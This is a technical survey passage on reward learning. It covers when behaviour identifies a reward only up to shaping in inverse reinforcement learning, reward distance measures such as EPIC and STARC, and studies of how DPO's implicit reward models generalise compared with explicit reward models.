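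For the F1 results, Gao and colleagues scored each step by the log-ratio of its own tokens, leaving out everything before it, because this worked better for all the implicit rewards. This complicates the explanation, because IPVRM's best results come from a quantity that it did not train directly. Its training target is the score of the whole prefix.

Gao and colleagues also checked whether the change in score from a single token predicts success. They stopped sampled solutions at random points, tried the five most likely next tokens, and let the model finish each solution once. Over 2,500 continuations, the correlation between the token's score and a right answer was 0.02. A low correlation is unsurprising, because most single tokens have little effect on the outcome and a single attempt is a noisy measure of the chance of success. They therefore treat the token score as a local guide for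 training and keep the final mark for judging the whole solution.

Reinforcement learning with IPVRM's token rewards gave better policies than reinforcement learning with final marks alone. Adding the token rewards to GRPO raised average accuracy from 14.5 to 16.3 on Qwen3-0.6B and from 33.5 to 36.3 on Qwen3-8B. On the smaller model, adding the cross-entropy reward instead lowered accuracy to 13.3, so inaccurate token rewards can be worse than none. The gains from IPVRM on the two Llama models were half a point or less. Gao and colleagues raised accuracy on the Qwen models further, to 16.7 and 37.7, by also updating likely tokens that the policy had not chosen, which is possible because a language model gives a log-ratio for every possible next token.

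Much of the improvement over the earlier implicit reward came from changing how the reward model is kept up to date. On Qwen3-0.6B, with updates to unchosen tokens in every case, the cross-entropy reward gave 14.7, training on prefixes raised this to 15.4, and balancing the new data raised it to 16.7. Balancing gives more weight to whichever outcome is rarer for a prompt. It also shifts the reward model's scores by an amount that depends on the prompt's success rate, which supplies the prompt-level constant that a log-ratio lacks. In a separate test on Llama-3.2-1B, unbalanced updates drove the reward model's accuracy towards chance, and the policy ended up worse than one trained with a frozen reward model.

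## What behaviour can and cannot determine about the reward

Even perfect knowledge of a soft-optimal expert's policy determines the reward only up to potential-based shaping. This theorem explains why DPO's log-ratio matches the reward only up to a constant for each prompt, and why IQ-Learn needs a penalty to fix the level of its Q-values in each state.

### One free number per state

Fix the transitions, the discount $\gamma$, the temperature $\beta$ and the reference policy $\mu$. Two rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ have the same soft-optimal policy if and only if some function $\Phi$ of the state satisfies

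$$r_1(s,a)-r_2(s,a)=\Phi(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\Phi(s')].$$

(Reversing the sign of $\Phi$ gives the form of shaping described in the first section.)

To prove the "if" direction, let $Q_2$ and $V_2$ solve the soft Bellman equation for $r_2$, and try $Q_1(s,a)=Q_2(s,a)+\Phi(s)$. Adding the same number to every Q-value in a state raises the soft value by that number, so $V_1=V_2+\Phi$. Then

$$r_1(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V_1(s')]=r_2(s,a)+\Phi(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V_2(s')]=Q_1(s,a),$$

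because the two terms in $\Phi(s')$ cancel. $Q_1$ therefore solves the soft Bellman equation for $r_1$, and that equation has only one solution. The policy depends only on $Q-V$, which is the same for both rewards.

For the "only if" direction, suppose both rewards produce the policy $\pi$. By the formula from the first section, $r_i=\beta\log(\pi/\mu)+V_i(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V_i(s')]$ for $i=1,2$. Subtracting the two equations cancels the log-ratio and leaves the required form, with $\Phi=V_1-V_2$.

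In 1999 Ng and colleagues showed that shaping preserves optimal policies, and Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving the economists' version of the full result in 2002. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved a constructive version for entropy-regularised agents. For any function of the state chosen as the soft value, exactly one reward produces both that value and the observed policy. They also count how much the policy leaves undetermined. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 40 unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only 30 independent numbers because the probabilities in each state add up to one. The remaining 10 unknowns are the values of $\Phi$. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theorem to general state and action spaces, and adds that the reward is also free wherever the expert has no chance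 of going.

The theorem applies to both separate pipelines and implicit rewards. Two rewards that differ by shaping give the demonstrations the same probability, so neither more demonstrations nor a separate reward network can distinguish them. IQ-Learn's penalty returns a single reward, but Kang points out that the penalty favours small rewards and is not evidence about the expert's reward. At convergence, AIRL recovers only the soft advantage $Q-V$, which economists compute directly from how often people choose each option. Maximum-entropy IRL with a few hand-picked features may also return a single reward, but only because the choice of features ruled out the others.

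An expert who never made mistakes would reveal even less about the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that such an expert's policy is compatible with every reward that makes the same actions optimal, no matter how much better those actions are than the others.

### Five rewards for one policy

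The two-state example from the section on IQ-Learn shows when this matters. From $s_0$, L ends the episode and R leads to $s_1$, where either of two actions ends it. The expert takes L 20% of the time and chooses each action at $s_1$ equally often. The logarithm of each action's probability is one reward that fits this behaviour. Adding a potential of 1 at $s_1$ lowers the reward for R from −0.22 to −1.22, raises the reward for each action at $s_1$ from −0.69 to 0.31, and leaves the policy unchanged.

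If L and R swap destinations, L goes to $s_1$ and R ends the episode. Under the first reward, the soft value of $s_1$ is 0, so L is worth −1.61 and R is worth −0.22, and the agent still takes L 20% of the time. Under the second reward, the soft value of $s_1$ is 1, so L is worth −0.61 and R is worth −1.22, and the agent takes L 65% of the time.

The table adds three more rewards that fit the original behaviour equally well.

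| How the reward is chosen | L | R | Each action at $s_1$ | Probability of L after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the expert's probability | −1.61 | −0.22 | −0.69 | 20% |
| L and the actions at $s_1$ set to zero | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 50% |
| Smallest average square (weak IQ-Learn penalty) | −0.46 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Potential of 1 at $s_1$ | −1.61 | −1.22 | 0.31 | 65% |
| Same reward for every action in a state | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 80% |

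In the first row the expert likes R for its own sake, while in the last row the expert has no preference between L and R themselves and wants to reach $s_1$. The original behaviour fits both motives equally well, and other choices of potential would give any predicted probability strictly between 0 and 100%.

The first row is the log-ratio reward, up to a constant. Its soft value is zero in every state regardless of where actions lead, so the old policy remains optimal for it in any environment at the same temperature. If the city closes a bridge, a driver retrained on the log-ratio keeps making the old turns. Cao and colleagues describe such rewards as assuming a myopic expert, one who ignores where actions lead.

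Computing the reward as $Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$ with the new next states does not help, because the old Q-function also solves the soft Bellman equation for that reward. The subtracted value cancels against the value the agent will collect, so retraining again reproduces the old policy. The same cancellation explains why shaping can preserve optimal policies in every environment, as Ng and colleagues proved, while the table's predictions differ. Their shaping term depends on the actual next state, so it changes with the transitions. The rewards in the table depend only on states and actions, so the potential of the old next state stays in the reward after the swap.

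### An action with a known reward

Economists usually remove the ambiguity with an anchor action, which is one action in every state whose reward they already know. Kang's example is Rust's study of bus maintenance, where the anchor is replacing the engine and its cost is part of the model. Write $a_s$ for the anchor in state $s$. With a plain entropy bonus and $\beta=1$, rearranging the reward formula for that action gives

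$$V(s)=r(s,a_s)-\log\pi(a_s\mid s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid s,a_s\big].$$

Only $V$ is unknown. For $\gamma<1$, the equation has exactly one solution, by the same shrinking argument as for the soft Bellman equation. $V$ then determines every other reward.

Suppose we know that the reward is −1.61 for L and 0.31 for the first action at $s_1$. Then $V(s_1)=0.31-\log 0.5=1$ and $V(s_0)=0$. The reward for R must be $-0.22+0-1=-1.22$, as in the fourth row.

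Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because whatever rewards we assign to the anchors, some reward function fits both them and the observed behaviour. Such a function is enough to reproduce the behaviour in the same environment, but predictions for a changed environment depend on the assigned values being true. For example, the prediction in the second row of the table is 50%, with the anchors set to zero for convenience. This would be wrong if the expert's reward were the one in the fourth row.

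### AIRL's conditions

AIRL tries to learn the split between reward and shaping instead. Its score is $g+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$, and the hope is that $g$ recovers the reward while $h$ absorbs the soft value. Kang proves that this works, up to a constant, under four conditions:

- The true reward and the learned $g$ depend only on the state.
- Transitions are deterministic.
- Every state is the next state of some transition, and the links between states that can follow the same state connect all of them.
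- Training reaches an exact optimum, at which the score equals the expert's soft advantage.

Let $\delta(s)$ be the error in $g$ and $\Delta(s)$ the error in $h$. At the exact optimum,

$$\delta(s)-\Delta(s)+\gamma\,\Delta(s')=0$$

for every possible transition. If two actions lead from $s$ to different next states, $\Delta$ must be equal at those states, since the other two terms are the same. The links spread this equality to every state, so $\Delta$ is a constant $c$ and the reward is off by the constant $(1-\gamma)c$.

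The last row of the table uses the first condition. If L and R earn the same reward, the expert's 4-to-1 preference for R must come entirely from the value of $s_1$, which is therefore $\log 4\approx1.39$. Each action in $s_1$ earns $1.39-0.69\approx0.69$. The common reward of L and R is undetermined because no transition leads back to $s_0$, so the table uses zero.

Allowing $g$ to depend on the action brings back the whole family of shaped rewards. When transitions are random, AIRL's score changes with the next state that occurs, while the advantage does not, so the two may never match exactly. Averaging over next states fixes this, but the reward is then determined only if the actions' outcomes vary enough to rule out every $\Delta$ except a constant. Cao and colleagues show that it is enough for each state to have as many actions with linearly independent outcome probabilities as it has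 possible next states.

They also clarify the connectivity condition, which the original AIRL paper did not state precisely. With deterministic transitions and a reward that depends only on the state, they prove that connectivity is necessary as well as sufficient. For example, suppose a map alternates strictly between junctions and roads. Adding $c$ to the reward at every junction and subtracting $c/\gamma$ on every road changes the total discounted reward of every route from a given starting point by the same amount, so no decision changes.

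The assumption of a state-only reward can conflict with the data, unlike the choice of anchor values. Both actions at $s_1$ end the episode, so a state-only reward makes them equally attractive. If the expert had chosen them 60% and 40% of the time, no state-only reward would fit those frequencies.

### More than one environment

Watching the same expert in the swapped environment would also resolve the ambiguity in the example. The odds of L there are $\tfrac14 e^{2V(s_1)}$, so an expert who takes L 65% of the time must have $V(s_1)=1$. This selects the fourth row, up to a shift that L and R share.

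Cao and colleagues prove a general version for two agents with the same reward but different transitions or discount factors. Each policy leaves one value function unknown, and requiring both policies to imply the same reward gives one linear equation for every state and action. These equations determine the reward up to a constant if the pair of environments is "value-distinguishing", meaning that, apart from constants, no potential in one environment changes the reward in the same way as a potential in the other. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the failures in the same way. If shaping one reward in both environments can give identical results, at least two rewards fit all the observed behaviour. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022)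 also starts from this two-expert result.

Different discount factors can help identify the reward because a patient expert and an impatient one weigh the same future differently, which separates immediate from later reward. In practice, we only have estimates of the policies and transitions. Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in those estimates can become large errors in the reward when the equations are poorly conditioned, as they are when the environments are nearly alike.

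A deadline can substitute for a second environment. If the reward is the same at every time step and the value at the deadline is known, the expert's last choice depends only on the immediate reward and that known value, while earlier choices also depend on what comes later. The way the policy changes as the deadline approaches therefore reveals information about the reward. For this to determine the reward up to a constant, every state must be reachable in the same number of steps, and different action sequences must vary enough in how long they spend in each state. Text generation fails the first requirement because a model that has added a token cannot return to the shorter text.

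All these results assume unlimited data. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, study a fixed log from an expert who always acts optimally, and aim to estimate the whole set of rewards compatible with the expert's behaviour, not just one. This set depends on where untried actions lead, which more data from the same source cannot reveal. They therefore estimate two sets, one containing only rewards that are certainly compatible and one containing every reward that might be. A reward in the first set is compatible and one outside the second is not, but the log cannot determine whether the rewards in between are compatible.

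### What preferences add

Skalse and colleagues compare types of data by which rewards would remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data of each type. A type of data is sufficient for a purpose if all those rewards give the same result for that purpose. By this test, demonstrations from a soft-optimal expert are sufficient for computing an optimal policy in the same environment, because shaping the reward does not change which policies are optimal.

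Comparisons between short segments can determine much more. If people choose between segments by total reward with Bradley–Terry noise, the exact choice probabilities for all possible segments determine the reward of every transition. In the two-state example, someone comparing R alone with L alone would prefer R 80% of the time under the first reward and 60% under the fourth. Comparing complete episodes would not separate these rewards, because L earns −1.61 under both and R followed by either action at $s_1$ earns −0.92 under both.

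This result relies on noise in people's choices, because how often they prefer one segment shows how much better it is. If they never made mistakes, their choices would show only which segment is better. The result also relies on people judging segments by their total reward. If they judge by advantage, as Contrastive Preference Learning assumes, they prefer R to L 80% of the time under either reward. Segment comparisons then contain no more information than the policy, and the shaping ambiguity remains.

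Skalse and colleagues identify a further ambiguity when rewards depend on the next state. Suppose a road is clear 90% of the time and blocked 10% of the time. A reward of 0 when it is clear and −10 when it is blocked averages −1, and so does a reward of −2 when it is clear and +8 when it is blocked. A driver's choice of road reflects only the average. If the road is instead blocked half the time, the averages become −5 and +3.

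They prove that this can happen for any state and action whose outcome probabilities change, even if we know the entire Q-function. No method that learns from behaviour alone can then guarantee a useful reward in the new environment. The result holds only if the reward can depend on the next state as well as the current state and action.

### Distances that ignore shaping

Even when the true reward is known, as in a simulator, researchers need a way to measure how far a learned reward is from it. Comparing the two numerically can mislead. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) notes that doubling a reward changes its numbers a lot but leaves its ranking of policies unchanged, while a tiny reward and its negative are numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders.

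*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), which first removes shaping and then measures correlation. It replaces each reward $R(s,a,s')$ with

$$R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are independent random states from one chosen distribution and $A$ is a random action. If shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward, the first correction cancels $\gamma\Phi(s')$, the second cancels $-\Phi(s)$, and the third removes the averages left over. EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two corrected rewards. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for perfect correlation and 1 for perfect negative correlation. As *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains, the result ignores scale, constant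 shifts and shaping.

The two corridor rewards compared earlier had a correlation of 0.35, although they differed only by shaping. EPIC would put them at distance zero, provided the shaping relation also held for impossible jumps, such as one from the start straight to the goal. EPIC evaluates rewards on such jumps because it draws the two states of a transition independently. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward may be inaccurate on these jumps, because nothing in its training resembled them. It proposes DARD, which instead computes the corrections from next states that can actually occur.

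*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* proves that the EPIC distance between a learned reward and the true one bounds how much true reward an agent loses by following the best policy for the learned reward. In its experiments, the distance also predicted how well policies trained on learned rewards performed, even in unseen environments. In the STARC paper, Skalse and colleagues argue that this bound is too weak because it covers only optimal policies, and training often stops short of the optimum. They define a worst-case loss over all pairs of policies and show that EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on it.

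Their own family of distances, STARC (standardised reward comparison), gives both bounds. One version fixes any policy $\pi$, computes its ordinary value $V^\pi$ under the reward, and replaces the reward with

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s')-V^\pi(s)+\gamma V^\pi(s')\big].$$

This is the advantage of each action under $\pi$. The method then divides this function by its size, to remove scale, and measures the distance between the two normalised functions. The method also removes the ambiguity over next states in the blocked-road example. Skalse and colleagues prove that any other distance with both bounds agrees with STARC up to constant factors. They also report that STARC tracked worst-case losses much more closely than EPIC or DARD in experiments.

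STARC's guarantees hold for one environment at a time. The STARC distance between the first and fourth rewards in the table is zero before the swap but not after it. EPIC does not use the transitions and would give the two rewards a nonzero distance even before the swap. A small EPIC distance is therefore more relevant evidence than a small STARC distance when someone plans to reuse a reward in another environment.

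### One constant per prompt

The ambiguity is simpler for a language model that answers a prompt once. If the whole response is a single action, no later state follows, and shaping only adds a constant for each prompt. This constant is the term $V(x)=\beta\log Z(x)$ missing from DPO's log-ratio. The policy therefore contains no information about how the rewards of answers to different prompts compare.

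Ranking answers to different prompts by log-ratio can put them in the wrong order of reward. Suppose $\beta=1$ and the reference model gives each of two possible answers to a prompt a probability of 0.5. If both answers to one prompt have a true reward of 10, the best policy keeps the probabilities at 0.5, so both log-ratios are zero. The same is true of a second prompt whose answers both have a reward of −10. On a third prompt, one answer has a reward of 0 and the other −20. The best policy almost always gives the first, whose log-ratio is about $\log 2\approx0.69$. The answer with a reward of 0 therefore ranks above the answers with a reward of 10.

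The missing constant matters for uses such as keeping only training examples above a fixed score or finding the prompts on which a model performs worst.

Training an explicit reward model on ordinary preference pairs also leaves the reward level for each prompt undetermined. The network still outputs some level, but that level comes from its initial weights and how it generalises between prompts.

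When every token counts as an action, the policy determines the reward up to one unknown number for each partial answer. If people care only about the finished response, every token before the last has a known reward of zero, which leaves only the value of the prompt unknown.

Further data can fill the gap. Knowing the reward of one answer fixes $V(x)$ for its prompt. If people also compare answers across all prompts, Skalse and colleagues' theorem on complete trajectories implies that the levels are determined up to a single constant shared by every prompt. Absolute marks, such as right or wrong, give a level directly.

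Unlike an explicit reward model, a bare log-ratio cannot store a reward level learned from such data, because the policy's probabilities must add up to one for every prompt, however good or bad the answers are. Scores that are comparable across prompts would require learning $V(x)$ separately and adding it to the log-ratio.

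## How well implicit and explicit reward models judge unseen text

The constant missing from a log-ratio doesn't affect the ranking of two answers to the same prompt. Researchers can therefore compare an implicit and an explicit reward model by training both on the same preference pairs, then counting how often each gives the preferred answer the higher reward on new pairs. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The explicit model is usually more accurate, but not on every kind of new text.

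### What a change of data costs

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained an explicit reward model and, with DPO, an implicit one from each of three instruction-tuned language models. They repeated this for each of three preference datasets. People chose the better answers in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, and GPT-4 chose them in UltraFeedback. Each reward model then judged unseen pairs from its own training source and from five other collections, such as summaries of Reddit posts and answers based on web searches.

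| Language model and training data | Same source, implicit (%) | Same source, explicit (%) | Other sources, implicit (%) | Other sources, explicit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, Arena | 74.6 | 75.3 | 59.2 | 62.2 |
| Gemma-2B, HH-RLHF | 70.8 | 70.8 | 59.7 | 64.1 |
| Gemma-2B, UltraFeedback | 74.8 | 77.5 | 62.0 | 65.6 |
| Gemma-7B, Arena | 81.2 | 79.1 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-7B, HH-RLHF | 75.3 | 71.7 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
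| Gemma-7B, UltraFeedback | 79.9 | 82.5 | 67.7 | 69.0 |
| Mistral-7B, Arena | 81.1 | 78.8 | 62.6 | 64.6 |
| Mistral-7B, HH-RLHF | 70.7 | 72.3 | 63.2 | 68.1 |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 81.7 | 81.6 | 66.4 | 69.2 |

On data from the training source, implicit and explicit reward models are equally accurate on average. On the other sources, the implicit model is less accurate in all nine rows, by 2.8 points on average. The largest loss Lin and colleagues report in any test is 7 points. In a few individual tests, the implicit model was more accurate. For example, Gemma-2B trained on Arena was about a point more accurate as an implicit model on two other collections of general chat.

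Data from another source can differ in its prompts, its responses or both, so Lin and colleagues also varied these separately with Gemma-2B. In one test they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but used new responses from two versions of Llama-3-8B. In the other they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. The implicit model did worse than the explicit one in both tests.

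The difference also affected policies trained with these rewards. In iterative DPO, the policy writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model picks the best and the worst, and DPO trains the policy on that pair. Lin and colleagues started from a Gemma-2B policy with a length-corrected win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. Two rounds of training raised the win rate to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and to 11.1% with the policy's own implicit reward.

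### DPO models on public benchmarks

Lambert and colleagues introduced RewardBench in 2024 to test reward models on chat, safety and reasoning. Lin and colleagues used it to compare their explicit and implicit Gemma-2B models. The explicit model averaged 68.5% after training on HH-RLHF and 69.4% after UltraFeedback, compared with 61.6% and 63.8% for the implicit model. After training on Arena, the implicit model scored higher, at 60.1% compared with 56.3%, mostly because it led by 12 points on reasoning.

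Published benchmark scores are harder to interpret than these, because the models on a leaderboard have usually been trained on different data. A DPO model's score also depends on having the right reference model. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes the usual workaround when that model is unavailable: treat its probability as 1 for every response. The reward is then a plain log-probability, which is biased towards short answers.

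*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a newer benchmark, tests whether a reward model can pick the answer that suits a particular user. Zhou and Li had language models answer each question in four different styles, such as terse and formal or chatty and long, then wrote a prompt to suit each answer. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation for a teenagers' safety workshop. All four answers can be correct, so the reward model has to pick the one whose style fits the prompt.

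Zhou and Li compared an explicit reward model with a DPO model, both 8-billion-parameter models from the Tulu 3 family with the same backbone. The explicit model ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly and the DPO model 55.4%. The explicit model was also better at picking the best of four answers. The shared backbone makes this a closer match than most leaderboard comparisons, but the two models' preference data may still differ. The best explicit model of similar size reached 70.0%, so the task is hard for explicit models too.

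### Two ways to compute a score

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause of the difference. They trained implicit and explicit reward models from the same language model, on the same preference pairs and with the same Bradley–Terry loss, so that only the formula for the reward differed.

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Write $h_{x,y}$ for the hidden state after the prompt $x$ and the whole response $y$. An explicit reward model multiplies it by a learned vector $u$:

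$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x,y)=\langle u,h_{x,y}\rangle.$$

The implicit reward is DPO's log-ratio, which adds up log-probabilities token by token. The language model computes each token's logit by multiplying the hidden state *before* that token by the token's own row in a matrix $U$, which has one row per vocabulary token. The implicit model therefore looks up each token separately, whereas the explicit model scores a summary of the finished text.

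To see how this affects learning, Razin and colleagues take one gradient step on a training pair and calculate how much it changes the reward of some other response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$. They assume that hidden states stay fixed, so that only $u$ or $U$ changes. For the explicit model, the change is

$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y)=\eta\,g\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\;h_{x,y_w}-h_{x,y_l}\big\rangle,$$

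where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the probability that the reward model currently gives to the wrong choice. The reward of $\bar y$ rises if its hidden state is more like that of the preferred response than that of the rejected one. Hidden states largely reflect meaning, so a response in entirely different words can still benefit.

For the implicit model, the change is approximately $\eta\,g\,\beta^2\,[S(y_w)-S(y_l)]$, where

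$$S(v)=\sum_{k,j}\rho_{k,j}(v)\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}},\;h_{x,v_{<j}}\big\rangle.$$

This sum compares every token $\bar y_k$ of the new response with every token $v_j$ of the training response. The hidden states still matter, but each comparison now has a weight that depends on the tokens themselves:

$$\rho_{k,j}(v)=\mathbb 1[\bar y_k=v_j]-\pi(\bar y_k\mid x,v_{<j})-\pi(v_j\mid\bar x,\bar y_{<k})+\sum_t\pi(t\mid\bar x,\bar y_{<k})\,\pi(t\mid x,v_{<j}).$$

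The first term is 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. The weight is always positive for identical tokens but can be negative for different ones, especially if each would have been likely in the other's place, as synonyms often are.

Suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and the model answers "yes" or "sure" with probability 0.4 each and "no" or "never" with probability 0.1 each. Training prefers "yes" to "no". Up to a common positive factor, the step changes the implicit rewards by:

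| Answer | Change in implicit reward |
|---|---|
| yes | +0.7 |
| no | −1.3 |
| sure | −0.3 |
| never | −0.3 |

The step raises the logit of "yes" and lowers that of "no" by the same amount. Because "yes" was more likely than "no", this lowers the probability of every other answer. "Sure" therefore loses reward even though it means the same as "yes", and it loses as much as "never" does. In an explicit model, the same step would raise the reward of "sure" and lower that of "never" if their hidden states resemble those of "yes" and "no" respectively.

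### The theorem about unseen tokens

Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this example. They again fix the hidden states, and assume that every training response is one token long, that both kinds of model can fit the training pairs perfectly, and that the learning rate is small enough. Under these assumptions, the implicit model's accuracy is exactly 50% throughout training when the test responses are single tokens that never appeared as responses in training.

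The proof uses the fact that training changes only the rows of $U$ for tokens that appear in the training responses. The rows for two unseen tokens keep their starting values, so the difference between their logits is the same as in the reference model. Both tokens therefore have the same log-ratio, and a tie counts as half a correct answer.

For the explicit model, training becomes logistic regression on hidden states. By a known result about logistic regression, $u$ then approaches the direction that separates preferred from rejected training responses by the widest margin. With enough training, the explicit model correctly ranks every new pair that this direction ranks correctly. This may include all new pairs or none, depending on how the original language model's hidden states are arranged.

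Fixing the hidden states removes one way an implicit model could learn about unseen words. In ordinary training the whole network changes, so the hidden state after the prompt can move towards the row for "yes". If the row for "sure" is similar, this movement also raises the probability of "sure". Razin and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out such effects and test whether its predictions hold when they train every parameter.

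The theorem is also limited to new responses. Im and Li proved under similar conditions that implicit models can generalise well to new prompts when the possible responses stay the same.

### Rewording the answers

The first test, which is close to the yes-or-no example, uses prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agree, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four that disagree, such as "My judgement: no". They trained four small language models to prefer agreement, then tested them on reworded responses such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward not really".

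Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly, even for new prompts. On the reworded responses, the explicit models still scored 100%, while the implicit models scored about 2%.

A score of 2% is much worse than guessing, so the implicit models were ranking the reworded answers backwards. The choice of words may have contributed, because both of the reworded responses that agree begin with "My", as do half of the original rejected responses. An implicit model that had learned to give "My" a low reward at the start of an answer would make this mistake. This fits the surface-token explanation, but it also means that a rewording without the shared first word might have lowered the score less.

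The second test used ordinary chat data. Razin and colleagues used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, training reward models from each three times on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs. GPT-4.1 reworded 200 test pairs and translated them into French and Spanish. In a manual check of 40 reworded responses, one had changed in meaning. The remaining test pairs came from mathematics and programming.

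The table also includes a generative verifier (the "Yes/No judge"), which Razin and colleagues trained to answer "Yes" for preferred responses and "No" for rejected ones.

| Test pairs | Explicit (%) | Yes/No judge (%) | Implicit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original wording | 75.2 | 71.4 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback, reworded | 68.7 | 66.7 | 57.9 |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5 | 66.0 | 61.6 |
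| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2 | 67.2 | 61.2 |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3 | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 56.5 | 59.3 |
| RewardBench programming | 75.4 | 78.6 | 83.0 |

The explicit model beat the implicit one in all 18 runs on the original wording and in all 18 on the reworded pairs. All the reward models ranked more than 99% of their training pairs correctly, so a failure to fit the training data does not explain the implicit models' worse results.

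Like an implicit model, the Yes/No judge computes its reward from a token probability, but the token is always "Yes". The response affects the reward only through the hidden state, as in an explicit model, and the judge's accuracy on chat is close to the explicit model's. The problem therefore comes from using the probabilities of the response's own words, not from using probabilities in general.

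The translation results fit the explanation less well. Translating the text into French replaces nearly every word, yet it lowered the implicit model's accuracy by only 3 points and the explicit model's by almost 11. If the implicit reward depended only on matching words, its accuracy in French should have been close to 50%. It must also depend on something that translation preserves, such as length or layout. Rewording the text in English lowered each model's accuracy by between 6 and 7 points, so it did not widen the gap between them either.

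Razin and colleagues answer that the original test pairs already differ in wording from the training text, because new answers to new prompts rarely repeat it. On this view, surface tokens cause even the 10.6-point gap in the first row. That is plausible, but then the rewording and translation results add little independent evidence.

### When the implicit model does better

After training on chat, the implicit models were much more accurate than the explicit ones on RewardBench mathematics and programming. Razin and colleagues had not expected explicit models to have a clear advantage when the subject changes, but their theory does not predict that implicit models would do so much better. They leave the explanation to future work.

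They also trained on 1,000 pairs of mathematical solutions from RewardMATH. Both kinds of model scored 97% on unseen pairs from the same dataset. On RewardBench mathematics, the explicit model scored 98.8% and the implicit one 51.5%, the largest gap on any ordinary dataset. The implicit model had scored 73.7% on the same test after training on chat, so training on mathematics made it worse at judging these answers than training on chat did.

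The explicit model's 98.8% is slightly higher than its score on data from its own training source. It may have learned a cue that the two datasets share, such as the style of the correct solutions, as well as how to find mistakes. The implicit model again scored higher on programming, with 74.0% to the explicit model's 60.4%. Neither kind of model could judge chat after training on mathematics, and both scored slightly below 50% on UltraFeedback.

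The two main studies disagree on some points. After training on UltraFeedback, Lin and colleagues' explicit model beat the implicit one by 11 points on RewardBench's reasoning questions, which consist of mathematics and programming. Razin and colleagues found the implicit model ahead in both subjects. Lin and colleagues also found almost no gap on data from the training source, while Razin and colleagues found a gap of more than 10 points on UltraFeedback.

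The amount of training data could explain part of this. Lin and colleagues trained on roughly 100,000 UltraFeedback examples, about fifty times as many as Razin and colleagues. With more examples, fewer words in the test responses are new, so if the surface-token explanation is right, the gap on familiar data should shrink. Training both kinds of model on increasing amounts of the same data would test this.

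### Is generating harder than judging?

Other researchers had suggested a different cause. Raising an answer's implicit reward means raising the probability that the model writes it, so a DPO model seems to have to learn to produce good answers, while an explicit reward model only has to recognise them. Recognising is often easier, just as checking a completed sudoku is faster than solving one. Lin and colleagues mention this conjecture, and Razin and colleagues trace it to papers by Dong and colleagues and by Singhal and colleagues.

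Razin and colleagues show that a model's implicit reward can rank every correct answer above every wrong one even if the model rarely generates a correct answer. Their construction starts with any reference model, multiplies the probability of each correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, and rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one. The implicit reward of every correct answer is then exactly $\delta$ higher than that of every wrong answer, but the probability of generating a correct answer has grown by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If the reference model generates a correct answer once in a billion attempts and $\delta=\beta$, the new model does so fewer than three times in a billion.

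The factor is small only if the margin $\delta$ is small compared with $\beta$. Razin and colleagues used $\beta=0.01$ in their experiments, and at that value a margin of 0.1 gives a factor of about 22,000. A model that separates all correct answers from all wrong ones by that margin must also raise the odds of a correct answer by at least this factor. If the model has to rank every possible string, judging with a wide margin can therefore require it to become much better at generating correct answers.

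In practice, an implicit reward model only has to rank the answers people show it, not write them. Razin and colleagues demonstrated this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network. They trained reward models from Pythia-1B on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one valid and one invalid route. On new networks, the implicit model ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly and the explicit model 98.0%. The implicit model produced no valid routes when asked to write one for each training and test network.

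This refutes the claim that an implicit model must learn to generate in order to judge, but difficulty in generating could still contribute to the gap on ordinary text. Razin and colleagues also leave open whether that difficulty explains why DPO policies are often worse than policies trained by reinforcement learning, which is a separate question from how accurately their rewards rank answers.

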